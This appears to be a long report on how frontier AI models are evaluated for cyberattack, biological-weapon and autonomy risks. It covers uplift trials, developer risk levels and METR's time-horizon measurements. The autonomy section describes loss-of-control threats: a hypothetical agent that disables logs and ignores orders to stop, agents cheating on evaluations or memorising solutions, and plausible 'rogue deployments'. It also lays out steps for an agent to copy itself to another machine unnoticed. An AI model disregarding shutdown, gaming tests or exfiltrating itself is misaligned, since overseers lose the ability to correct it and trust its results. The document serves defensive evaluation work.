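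Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what technical users could not do in 2025. That seems likely, although the researchers ran the agents themselves and no novices took part. The best earlier evidence that a beginner could do it comes from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which describes a systems engineer with no hacking experience who solved four of five competition puzzles with an AI tool. That evidence is weak because she was both the researcher and the only main subject.

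An uplift trial takes months to recruit for, run and analyse, while the models change every few weeks. Once an agent can do the whole task, the skill of the person using it hardly matters, so a test of the model alone is a reasonable substitute for a trial. Trials remain useful for attacks that still need a person, such as deceiving an employee over several weeks.

### How Microsoft turns results into a risk level

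The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several ways a developer could set its limits. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability and size of the harm would be the most direct guide, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which fall between the two.

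Microsoft's February 2026 framework assesses a model in four stages:

1. Microsoft screens the model with benchmarks of general ability: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, handling long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It does this several times during development and at least every six months.
2. If the model shows frontier-level ability, it gets a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial tests, elicitation and a review of circumstances outside the model. Microsoft then rates it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability.
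3. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards. Microsoft then tests the model again, and pauses development and deployment if it can't bring the risk down to medium or low.
4. Executives decide whether to release the model, based on a written case that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Microsoft's screening covers six abilities, none of which is hacking. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning at present and plans to test for dangerous abilities more directly as evaluations improve. This makes sense for large general models, which usually get better at hacking as they get better at programming, but it is riskier for specialised models. Microsoft screens a model again if further training used more than a third of the original computation, but Wei and colleagues improved a model's hacking with only 33 examples.

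The framework has separate scales for biological and other weapons and for autonomy. The table gives the one for cyberattacks.

| Level | What the model can do | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help gather public information about cyber threats, but not meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Ordinary company rules |
| Medium | Help a low-skilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets, but not the attack itself | Ordinary company rules |
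| High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or writing complex malware | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways | Further review and safeguards |

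These levels are written in the language of security, and someone who knows real attackers can picture the cases they describe. They are much less helpful for interpreting test results, because Microsoft doesn't say what success rate counts as "meaningful" or how many failed attempts would justify a rating of low. The top two levels also overlap, since a novice who finds zero-days with a model's help seems to fit both.

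In RAND's follow-up, agents solved challenges that had defeated technical users, with almost no skill from the person instructing them. That could justify a rating of high or critical if the flaws resemble those in important real systems, or a lower rating if they are practice flaws that no well-run company would leave unfixed. A security expert has to judge which rating fits, because the score alone isn't enough to decide.

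Developers sometimes choose a risk level as a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes "High" in OpenAI's framework as a "conservative deployment posture" that early warning signs can trigger. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Treating such a model as high-risk is sensible because a few failures prove little. But a published level then partly reflects the developer's caution, so two models at the same level may differ a good deal in ability.

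*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries to replace such judgements with numbers. Experts, and language models playing experts, estimate how a given score on Cybench or BountyBench would change factors such as the chance that an attack succeeds. A computer then samples repeatedly from their estimates to produce a range for the total risk. The method has the advantage of making every assumption visible, but its central step is still a guess about how much a model with a given puzzle score would help a criminal.

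### Which parts of an attack become cheaper

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* starts with the stages of an attack, rather than a model's test score, and examines which ones AI makes faster or cheaper. For example, an intrusion might take a criminal 100 hours: 20 to study the company, 50 to develop an exploit, 20 to move through the network unnoticed and 10 to steal the data. A model that did all the research would save him 20 hours, while one that wrote the exploit in an hour would save him 49 and might spare him from hiring a specialist. But neither model would help him steal the data if he always got caught while moving through the network.

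This makes it easier to see which results matter. A large improvement on exploit-writing tasks reduces the time this attack takes far more than an equal improvement in summarising public information. It also shows why the lack of progress Irregular measured in GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade detection could matter more than the model's perfect score on finding and exploiting flaws. The approach's weakness is that the hours are estimates and differ between criminals. Stages also affect one another, because an exploit that is quick to develop lets an attacker choose among more targets and pick one with poor monitoring.

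The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar method, which it calls bottleneck assessments. Evaluators check whether a model is significantly better than existing tools at the steps that hold attackers back. The Forum lists these steps as planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a network, and attacking a hardened target without help. Microsoft also uses bottlenecks, to rule out some attack scenarios early.

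The Forum finds that its members agree on two main dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that carries out whole attacks by itself. Nearly every company also treats finding zero-days as a major step. But the Forum says that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift is, what counts as state-of-the-art security, or which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because one evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

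The thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers, though the second half of Microsoft's critical level is an exception. The Forum acknowledges that skilled and well-funded groups could do the most harm, even if they gain less from a model at first. A trial with novices can't show how much such a group would gain. People who have hunted or imitated these groups professionally can judge this better, but their judgment will be an informed opinion.

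### What threat intelligence can supply

Security companies and government agencies collect *threat intelligence*, information about real attackers and how they work. This information is probably the most valuable thing a team with a security background brings to this stage. The Forum points developers to sources such as the M-Trends report by Mandiant, Google's security firm, which draws on incidents its staff have investigated. A team can learn from such records which techniques criminals use, how much skill and money they have, and where they get stuck. An evaluator without them might spend months testing a model on a kind of attack that hardly anyone attempts.

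However, the records cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and they describe what attackers did before they had the model under test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers by how long they spend pursuing a goal. It had to use two existing datasets as rough substitutes because neither specifically covered the planning of AI-assisted attacks. It also added categories for attacks that take less than a week or less than a day, in case AI shortens them. Aguirre and colleagues want threat analysts and AI developers to build a shared database that links misuse of AI to actual attacks, which would provide some of the missing data.

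An evaluator couldn't use even a perfect record of past attacks to work out how many runs she needs, whether her attempts are independent or whether a difference is due to chance. These are questions of measurement design, and people who hunt intruders get little practice in answering them.

Threat intelligence is also a poor guide to total harm once attacks become cheap. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* observes that large companies can plan their defences because only a few groups can sustain an attack on a well-protected network. If AI lowers the cost, that number could grow. Suppose 1,000 novices try to break into companies each year and 1% succeed, causing 10 break-ins. A model that triples their success rate has an uplift ratio of 3. If its help also leads 2,000 more people to try, there are 90 break-ins, nine times as many. An uplift trial recruits its participants, so it can't measure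 how many people would decide to start on their own. The early help that novices got in RAND's trial suggests that more people could start.

Tests of attacking ability leave out what defenders gain from the same models. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations with active defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, though they concede that these would cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Microsoft's framework allows for such effects in its wider review but includes no method for measuring them. Finding flaws is only part of defenders' work, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws shows. An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, before defenders have received and installed a patch.

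## Testing for help with biological weapons

A cyber evaluator can test whether a model's attack works by running it against a computer set up as a target. Nobody can safely run a biological attack, so a biology evaluator has to measure something that resembles part of it, such as answers to questions or harmless laboratory work, and infer the real danger from the results. The other steps are the same as in a hacking test.

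| Step | Hacking test | Biological test | Expertise the biological test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers and targets matter | Who might try, and where they would get stuck | Biology, and knowledge of violent groups |
| Task | A vulnerable website or network | Questions, written plans or harmless laboratory work | Biology |
| Check | A program compares the flag | An answer key, a panel of experts or a laboratory measurement | Biology |
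| Comparison | Other models, or people without the model | People with only the internet, or experts | Trial design |
| Conclusion | How far the model could carry an attack | Whether its help makes a weapon more likely | Biology, intelligence and statistics |

### Whose abilities the model might raise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety compares six companies' frameworks and finds slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. As with the cyber thresholds, nobody has defined "significantly", so each developer has to use its own judgement.

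The companies also used different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with what was online in 2023, and OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021. Amazon and Meta used whatever was public at the time of the test. If the baseline moves every year, each new model can seem to add little even as people's abilities grow a great deal. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Forum doubts that it will suit later conditions.

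Security testers' experience with threat modelling helps here, but they know where attackers get stuck in computer networks, not in laboratories. A model that solves an easy part of the biology may not make anyone more likely to succeed.

### Question sets

The nearest equivalent of a capture-the-flag puzzle is a question with a fixed answer, like those in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research. A harmless question in the same style might describe a dish of cells that have stopped growing and list several statements about the cause. The model has to pick out every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

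According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better on a virology test in early 2025 than 94% of virologists answering questions in their own specialties. A program can mark the answers, so the test is quick to repeat with each new model. A security team could run such a test without help, but it couldn't write the questions or notice a mistake in the answer key.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on this and seven other sets of computer-based tasks. Some novices were given language models, and the others could use only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Overall, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

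The novices with models also beat the experts, who had used only the internet, on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models, so a trial can underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve.

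Some of these biology novices were expert red teamers. In a hacking test they could have designed the tasks and judged the results.

Newer tests try to get closer to a scientist's daily work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data, because the images in published papers may be clearer than what scientists usually see. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; not the older LAB-Bench question set) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step.

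One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. A trained biologist could supply such a hint and a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may help them by very different amounts. The scores are rough because each agent attempted each task only once, and the laboratory's decision counted as the right answer even though another choice might have worked.

### Plans that nobody may carry out

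In expert red teaming, biologists question a model at length and judge whether its ideas would be dangerous. The Forum considers this well suited to finding out whether a model can generate or assess ideas for a biological threat. Experts can follow up on surprising answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. But their judgment doesn't show how much the model would help someone who knows less biology.

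Researchers can add a comparison group by having some teams plan a biological attack with a model and others without one. RAND did this with 15 teams and models from summer 2023, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, the study could reliably detect only a large difference.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 participants, 139 of them in the biological part. The biological part was open only to people who had taken at least one college-level course in the life sciences but had not completed a degree in the field. Each participant received the life history, motives and budget of a fictional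 attacker.

One group planned using only the internet and another using a model. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers separate the model's help with starting a plan from its help with improving one. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed. If they disagreed too much, another expert joined them.

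The study found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and updated its filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

The biological result is less reassuring than it sounds because the criteria for counting an improvement were strict. It had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. A model that greatly helped beginners start a plan but did little for people revising one would not have met these criteria. Strict criteria reduce false alarms, but missing a real effect is the greater concern in a safety test.

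The experts also had to estimate whether each plan would work, since nobody may carry out the plans. Gupta and colleagues call this an irreducible limit of such research. In ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks built on real flaws, success could be measured directly by whether the model captured the flag.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Written plans can't test it, so in 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

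The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work without instruction on five tasks, which included growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

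Each task had a measurable standard for success. Two couriers collected the groups' samples and mixed them before handing them over, so the people taking the measurements couldn't tell who had used AI. This kind of check is objective, like a flag in a hacking challenge, but it needs equipment, trained staff and living material that takes days to grow.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

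The AI group showed some signs of greater partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

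The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this trial with the one by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some of the trouble in the laboratory was digital.

In one task, participants first chose materials from a list on a computer and then did the laboratory work. By the original scoring, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But the scoring gave credit to people who requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on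 part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), and poor laboratory skills may explain fewer of the failures than the original scoring suggested. The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

A security tester might well have spotted the weakness in the scoring, since asking for half the items on the shelf is an obvious way to beat it. But identifying which combinations would have worked required biological knowledge.

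Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that inexperience is a weak protection because misuse may require only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because novices found cell culture much easier than the designers had assumed. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks within eight weeks, which counts against their argument. The models have changed enough since then that the trial can't show how much a novice could do today.

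### Why the substitute is weaker than in hacking

The steps used to break into a practice website should also work on any other site with the same flaw and defences. Making a harmless virus uses some of the skills needed for a dangerous one, but leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. The Forum points out that lack of access to a laboratory or dangerous materials may stop someone who has learned a great deal from a model. An evaluator can't test those barriers by letting volunteers try to get past them.

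The checks are also slow and expensive. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is about $12,400 per participant, compared with $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through AISI's hardest cyber range. Much of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly cheap. But four new frontier models came out while it was running, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

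METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used between trials are still a good guide. This only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

Restricted information makes the results harder to verify. Cybersecurity researchers can publish an exploit once the flaw is patched, and others can then repeat the work. No comparable fix would make a recipe for a pathogen safe to publish, so evaluators may have to keep the most important questions and answers private, and outsiders then have to trust the evaluators' summary.

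Even a clear rise in laboratory success wouldn't translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast is an opinion, but in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, also treats what the evaluations measure as quite different from an estimate of real-world risk.

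Automation may reduce the need for practical laboratory skill. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. Such laboratories could make harmless test tasks quicker to run, but evaluators would also have to ask what a novice could do with access to one.

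### Who can judge Microsoft's biological levels

Microsoft uses one scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its levels depend on the education of the person using the model and on whether the threat is already known. The table rearranges the top three levels to show these two factors.

| Person using the model | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Critical, if the model significantly lowers the barriers | No level given |
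| Medium-skilled, for example with a science or engineering education | High, if the uplift is meaningful | No level given |
| Expert with PhD-level education in a related field | Medium, if the model gives some assistance | High if the uplift is meaningful, and critical if the threat is also highly dangerous |

A model is at the low level if it doesn't answer questions about developing and delivering these weapons, or answers only with public information. Failure to answer is an odd measure of ability, because a model may refuse questions that it could answer in detail. Microsoft rates models before adding safeguards and requires evaluators to draw out their full ability, but this solves the problem only if the evaluators also get past the refusals that the model learned in training.

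Whoever applies the scale has to know what is already public and whether a threat is new. A biologist can judge this within her own field, but a virologist may know little about toxins. The evaluator also has to judge whether the help would make a meaningful difference to a person with a given education, and even experts are poor at predicting that. Before Active Site's results came out, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of each group did.

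The published trials also don't match Microsoft's categories well. About four-fifths of Active Site's novices came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and half of all the novices came from biological fields. All participants in the biological part of Amazon's study had taken a relevant course. Most of these people resemble Microsoft's medium-skilled user, so the trials provide better evidence about the high level than about the low-skilled half of the critical one. Neither trial tested trained biologists with PhDs, who appear at three of Microsoft's four levels. METR expects trials with such experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

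Anthropic also distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which roughly matches Microsoft's high level. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 bases much the same conclusion on a whole set of evaluations, in which the model still had several of the weaknesses behind the judgement on Mythos 5.1. Deciding which weaknesses would hold back a weapons programme requires knowing how such programmes work.

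Microsoft brings in outside experts for some evaluations, and the internal experts who decide when to do this must be independent of the team developing the model. This rule makes it harder for developers to avoid an unwelcome opinion, but it doesn't define how much uplift is "meaningful".

### What security testers can still do

Safeguard tests become more important once a model is capable enough to help with biological weapons. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable because it has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If a tester can get round Fable's safeguards, restricting access to Mythos does little to keep the model's dangerous capabilities from the public.

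Novices may not need a security tester's skill to get past a model's safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. The figure is self-reported and based on models from 2025, so it doesn't show how well today's safeguards work. Testers still have good reason to imitate an ordinary, persistent user as well as a clever attacker.

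Biologists still have to decide what the safeguards should block. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A security tester can measure how often a filter lets a forbidden question through, but can't easily tell whether a question about toxins comes from ordinary medical research.

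Security testers could also help run the trials, because they are good at anticipating how participants might get access to blocked tools or test questions. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, and assigned people to groups with a procedure that would reveal any tampering. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using AI. Zhang and colleagues gave their question sets code names to discourage cheating, but a few participants still found some of the questions online.

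Security red teams also know how to restrict access to sensitive results, although they would have to give up their habit of publishing a finding once the flaw is fixed. Before the paper came out, Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts consider the risks of publishing it.

Tools like PyRIT could send thousands of biological questions to a model and sort the answers, but the sorting can be misleading. In Amazon's study, a program searched the conversations for words typical of technical instructions, which could show that the model had given instructions but not how good they were. It found such words in at least 96% of cases for every type of weapon, but human experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones.

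### Would hiring biologists be enough?

A security-derived team can hire biologists or contract them, as Amazon did with its experts from Nemesys Insights. The biologists can write the tasks and judge the answers, which fills the team's most obvious gap. If the team only asks them to mark answers as dangerous or harmless, however, it gets a better safeguard test but still no measure of uplift.

This is partly cultural, since penetration testers learn to look for one success and report it. But biologists don't automatically do better. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic used expert red teams but relied on qualitative judgements, without control groups or preset statistical thresholds. Amazon's study had both because its designers decided before the test whom to compare and what result would count.

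A security team could adopt that practice with few other changes. Finding people to run the trials may be harder. METR considers talent a bigger obstacle than money, and says the scarcest people are those who can handle operations: recruiting volunteers, getting ethics approval and keeping a laboratory running for weeks.

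## Testing for autonomy and loss of control

An evaluator can test how well a model works alone by giving it a long task on a computer, leaving it to work and checking the result, much as in a hacking test. Testing whether people could still control the model is a separate problem and much harder.

*Autonomy* is what a model can do unaided on long tasks, including AI research. *Loss of control* means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Microsoft defines it by a model's abilities, such as deceiving the people in charge of it, but the model's tendencies matter just as much.

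Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its web servers. If the agent can keep them running for a month without help, it is highly autonomous. If it switches off the logs because they slow the servers down, and carries on after being told to stop, the company is losing control of it. A less capable agent might be just as inclined to ignore the company but get stuck before it did much harm.

### How METR builds long tasks

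METR measures autonomy mainly by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate. A task's length is the time a human takes to do it. Each task needs a clear goal, a computer to work on, a way to score the result and a figure for how long a human takes. A program can often do the scoring, so getting the human time is the expensive part.

A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, explains how METR timed people. METR paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks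 look shorter than they are, because someone who would have needed ten hours isn't included in the average.

Models soon became too capable for these tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that models had nearly saturated the task set. It contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

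Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one. That is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

METR's newer set therefore relies mostly on estimates of human time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If every estimate is twice the true time, the horizon will also be twice as long as it should be, but its doubling time will stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks are too long, progress will look faster than it is.

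### The November 2026 results

On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach a horizon of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. (Faisal describes the horizon as a full working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half days.)

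The old and new tasks seem to give different estimates. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, nine months of doubling at this rate would have taken the best models to about 68 hours. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or the February estimate was too high, which its wide confidence interval allows.

METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. If both findings are right, a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

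One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a program can check for it. But the set contains few judgement tasks, so nobody can say how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Ordinary work is also messier than most test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when a program checks it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) at the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

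The investor Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difference using internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. According to Faisal, Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly five and eleven hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam had to adjust the OpenAI figure and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness.

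The lower figures are probably the better guide for an employer. They are less reassuring for someone worried about a dangerous agent, because an agent can run on a stolen server without writing code that a colleague would approve.

### Testing whether a model can do AI research

AI research gets special attention because a model that is good at it could help build more dangerous models. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* adds that progress could become too fast for a company's tests to reveal new dangers in time. The table shows three of the tests Meta gave its language model Muse Spark.

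| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark's result | Level Meta considers worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard tasks | Solve real software problems that take a person more than an hour | Solved 42.9% | About 50% |
| MLE-Bench, 30 tasks | Build and train models for past machine-learning competitions | Earned a medal in 15.8% of attempts | 60% |
| AIRS-Bench, 20 tasks | Do research from the first idea to the final result, with no code to start from | Beat the best published human result on 5 tasks, though not every time | None given |

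Interpreting these results takes professional experience in training models. On MLE-Bench, Muse Spark had up to 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four on average. Meta treats this as a sign of limited ability, but it may also reflect weak elicitation, since a harness that told the model to keep improving its work might have raised the score. The harness does affect scores on this test. Meta measured 18.6% for GPT-5.4, whereas OpenAI had reported 23.3%, and Meta attributes the gap to the different harnesses.

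Claude Opus 4.6 earned medals in 52% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 41%, but Meta's staff read the records and found that both models seemed to have memorised winning solutions to some of the competitions. A security tester would know to look for such shortcuts, but recognising one requires knowing the winning solutions and how likely a model is to arrive at one by itself.

METR has also begun to measure how much models help human researchers. In its pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one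 model to the next rather than uplift over ordinary tools. A program can time the script, but a machine-learning engineer has to confirm that the faster version still trains the model properly.

Inside a company, evaluators can look for the acceleration itself, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

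Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That rate is within METR's interval, but on this reading a new family of models explains part of the rise. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing how AI companies make progress, which penetration testing doesn't teach.

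### Where hacking skills carry over

A security team already has much of the equipment for autonomy tests, including sandboxes, harnesses and automatic scoring. Its experience checking hacking transcripts for shortcuts is also useful. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

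The overlap is greatest in tests of whether an agent could escape its owner. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing. That conclusion is still very uncertain, and testing the separate steps of a rogue deployment can reduce the uncertainty.

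Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether an agent could copy itself to another machine. She could put a small, harmless model in the sandbox in place of the agent's own files, and ask the agent to do the following:

1. Find the model's files and a password for a machine with suitable chips.
2. Log in to that machine without setting off an alarm.
3. Copy the files, which for a real model would be large enough to show up in the network traffic.
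4. Install the right software, start the copy and keep it running.

A program can send the copy a message and record whether it answers. A penetration tester could design the first three steps, since intruders also steal passwords and move large files unnoticed. Designing the fourth takes someone who runs language models. Some unplanned evidence on the early steps already exists from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

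The third step also suggests a defence. For models at its critical level, Microsoft expects to need physical limits on how much data can pass between the machines holding a model and the outside world. Security testers are well suited to checking whether these limits work.

### Microsoft's levels for autonomy

Microsoft's scale for autonomy uses human working time, as METR does.

| Level | What the model can do by itself |
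|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks that take a person a few hours, but someone has to step in when complex errors occur or the operating environment changes |
| High | A range of general tasks equal to several days of human work, correcting complex errors along the way, or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of a human expert |
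| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour and with a major gain in speed |

These levels are easier to compare with test results than the cyber and biological ones, because they refer to hours and days instead of "meaningful uplift". A 27-hour horizon would put the best public models at the high level if only task length counted. But METR's figure is for success half the time, and Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed. An evaluator can't fill this gap by requiring near-certain success, because according to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

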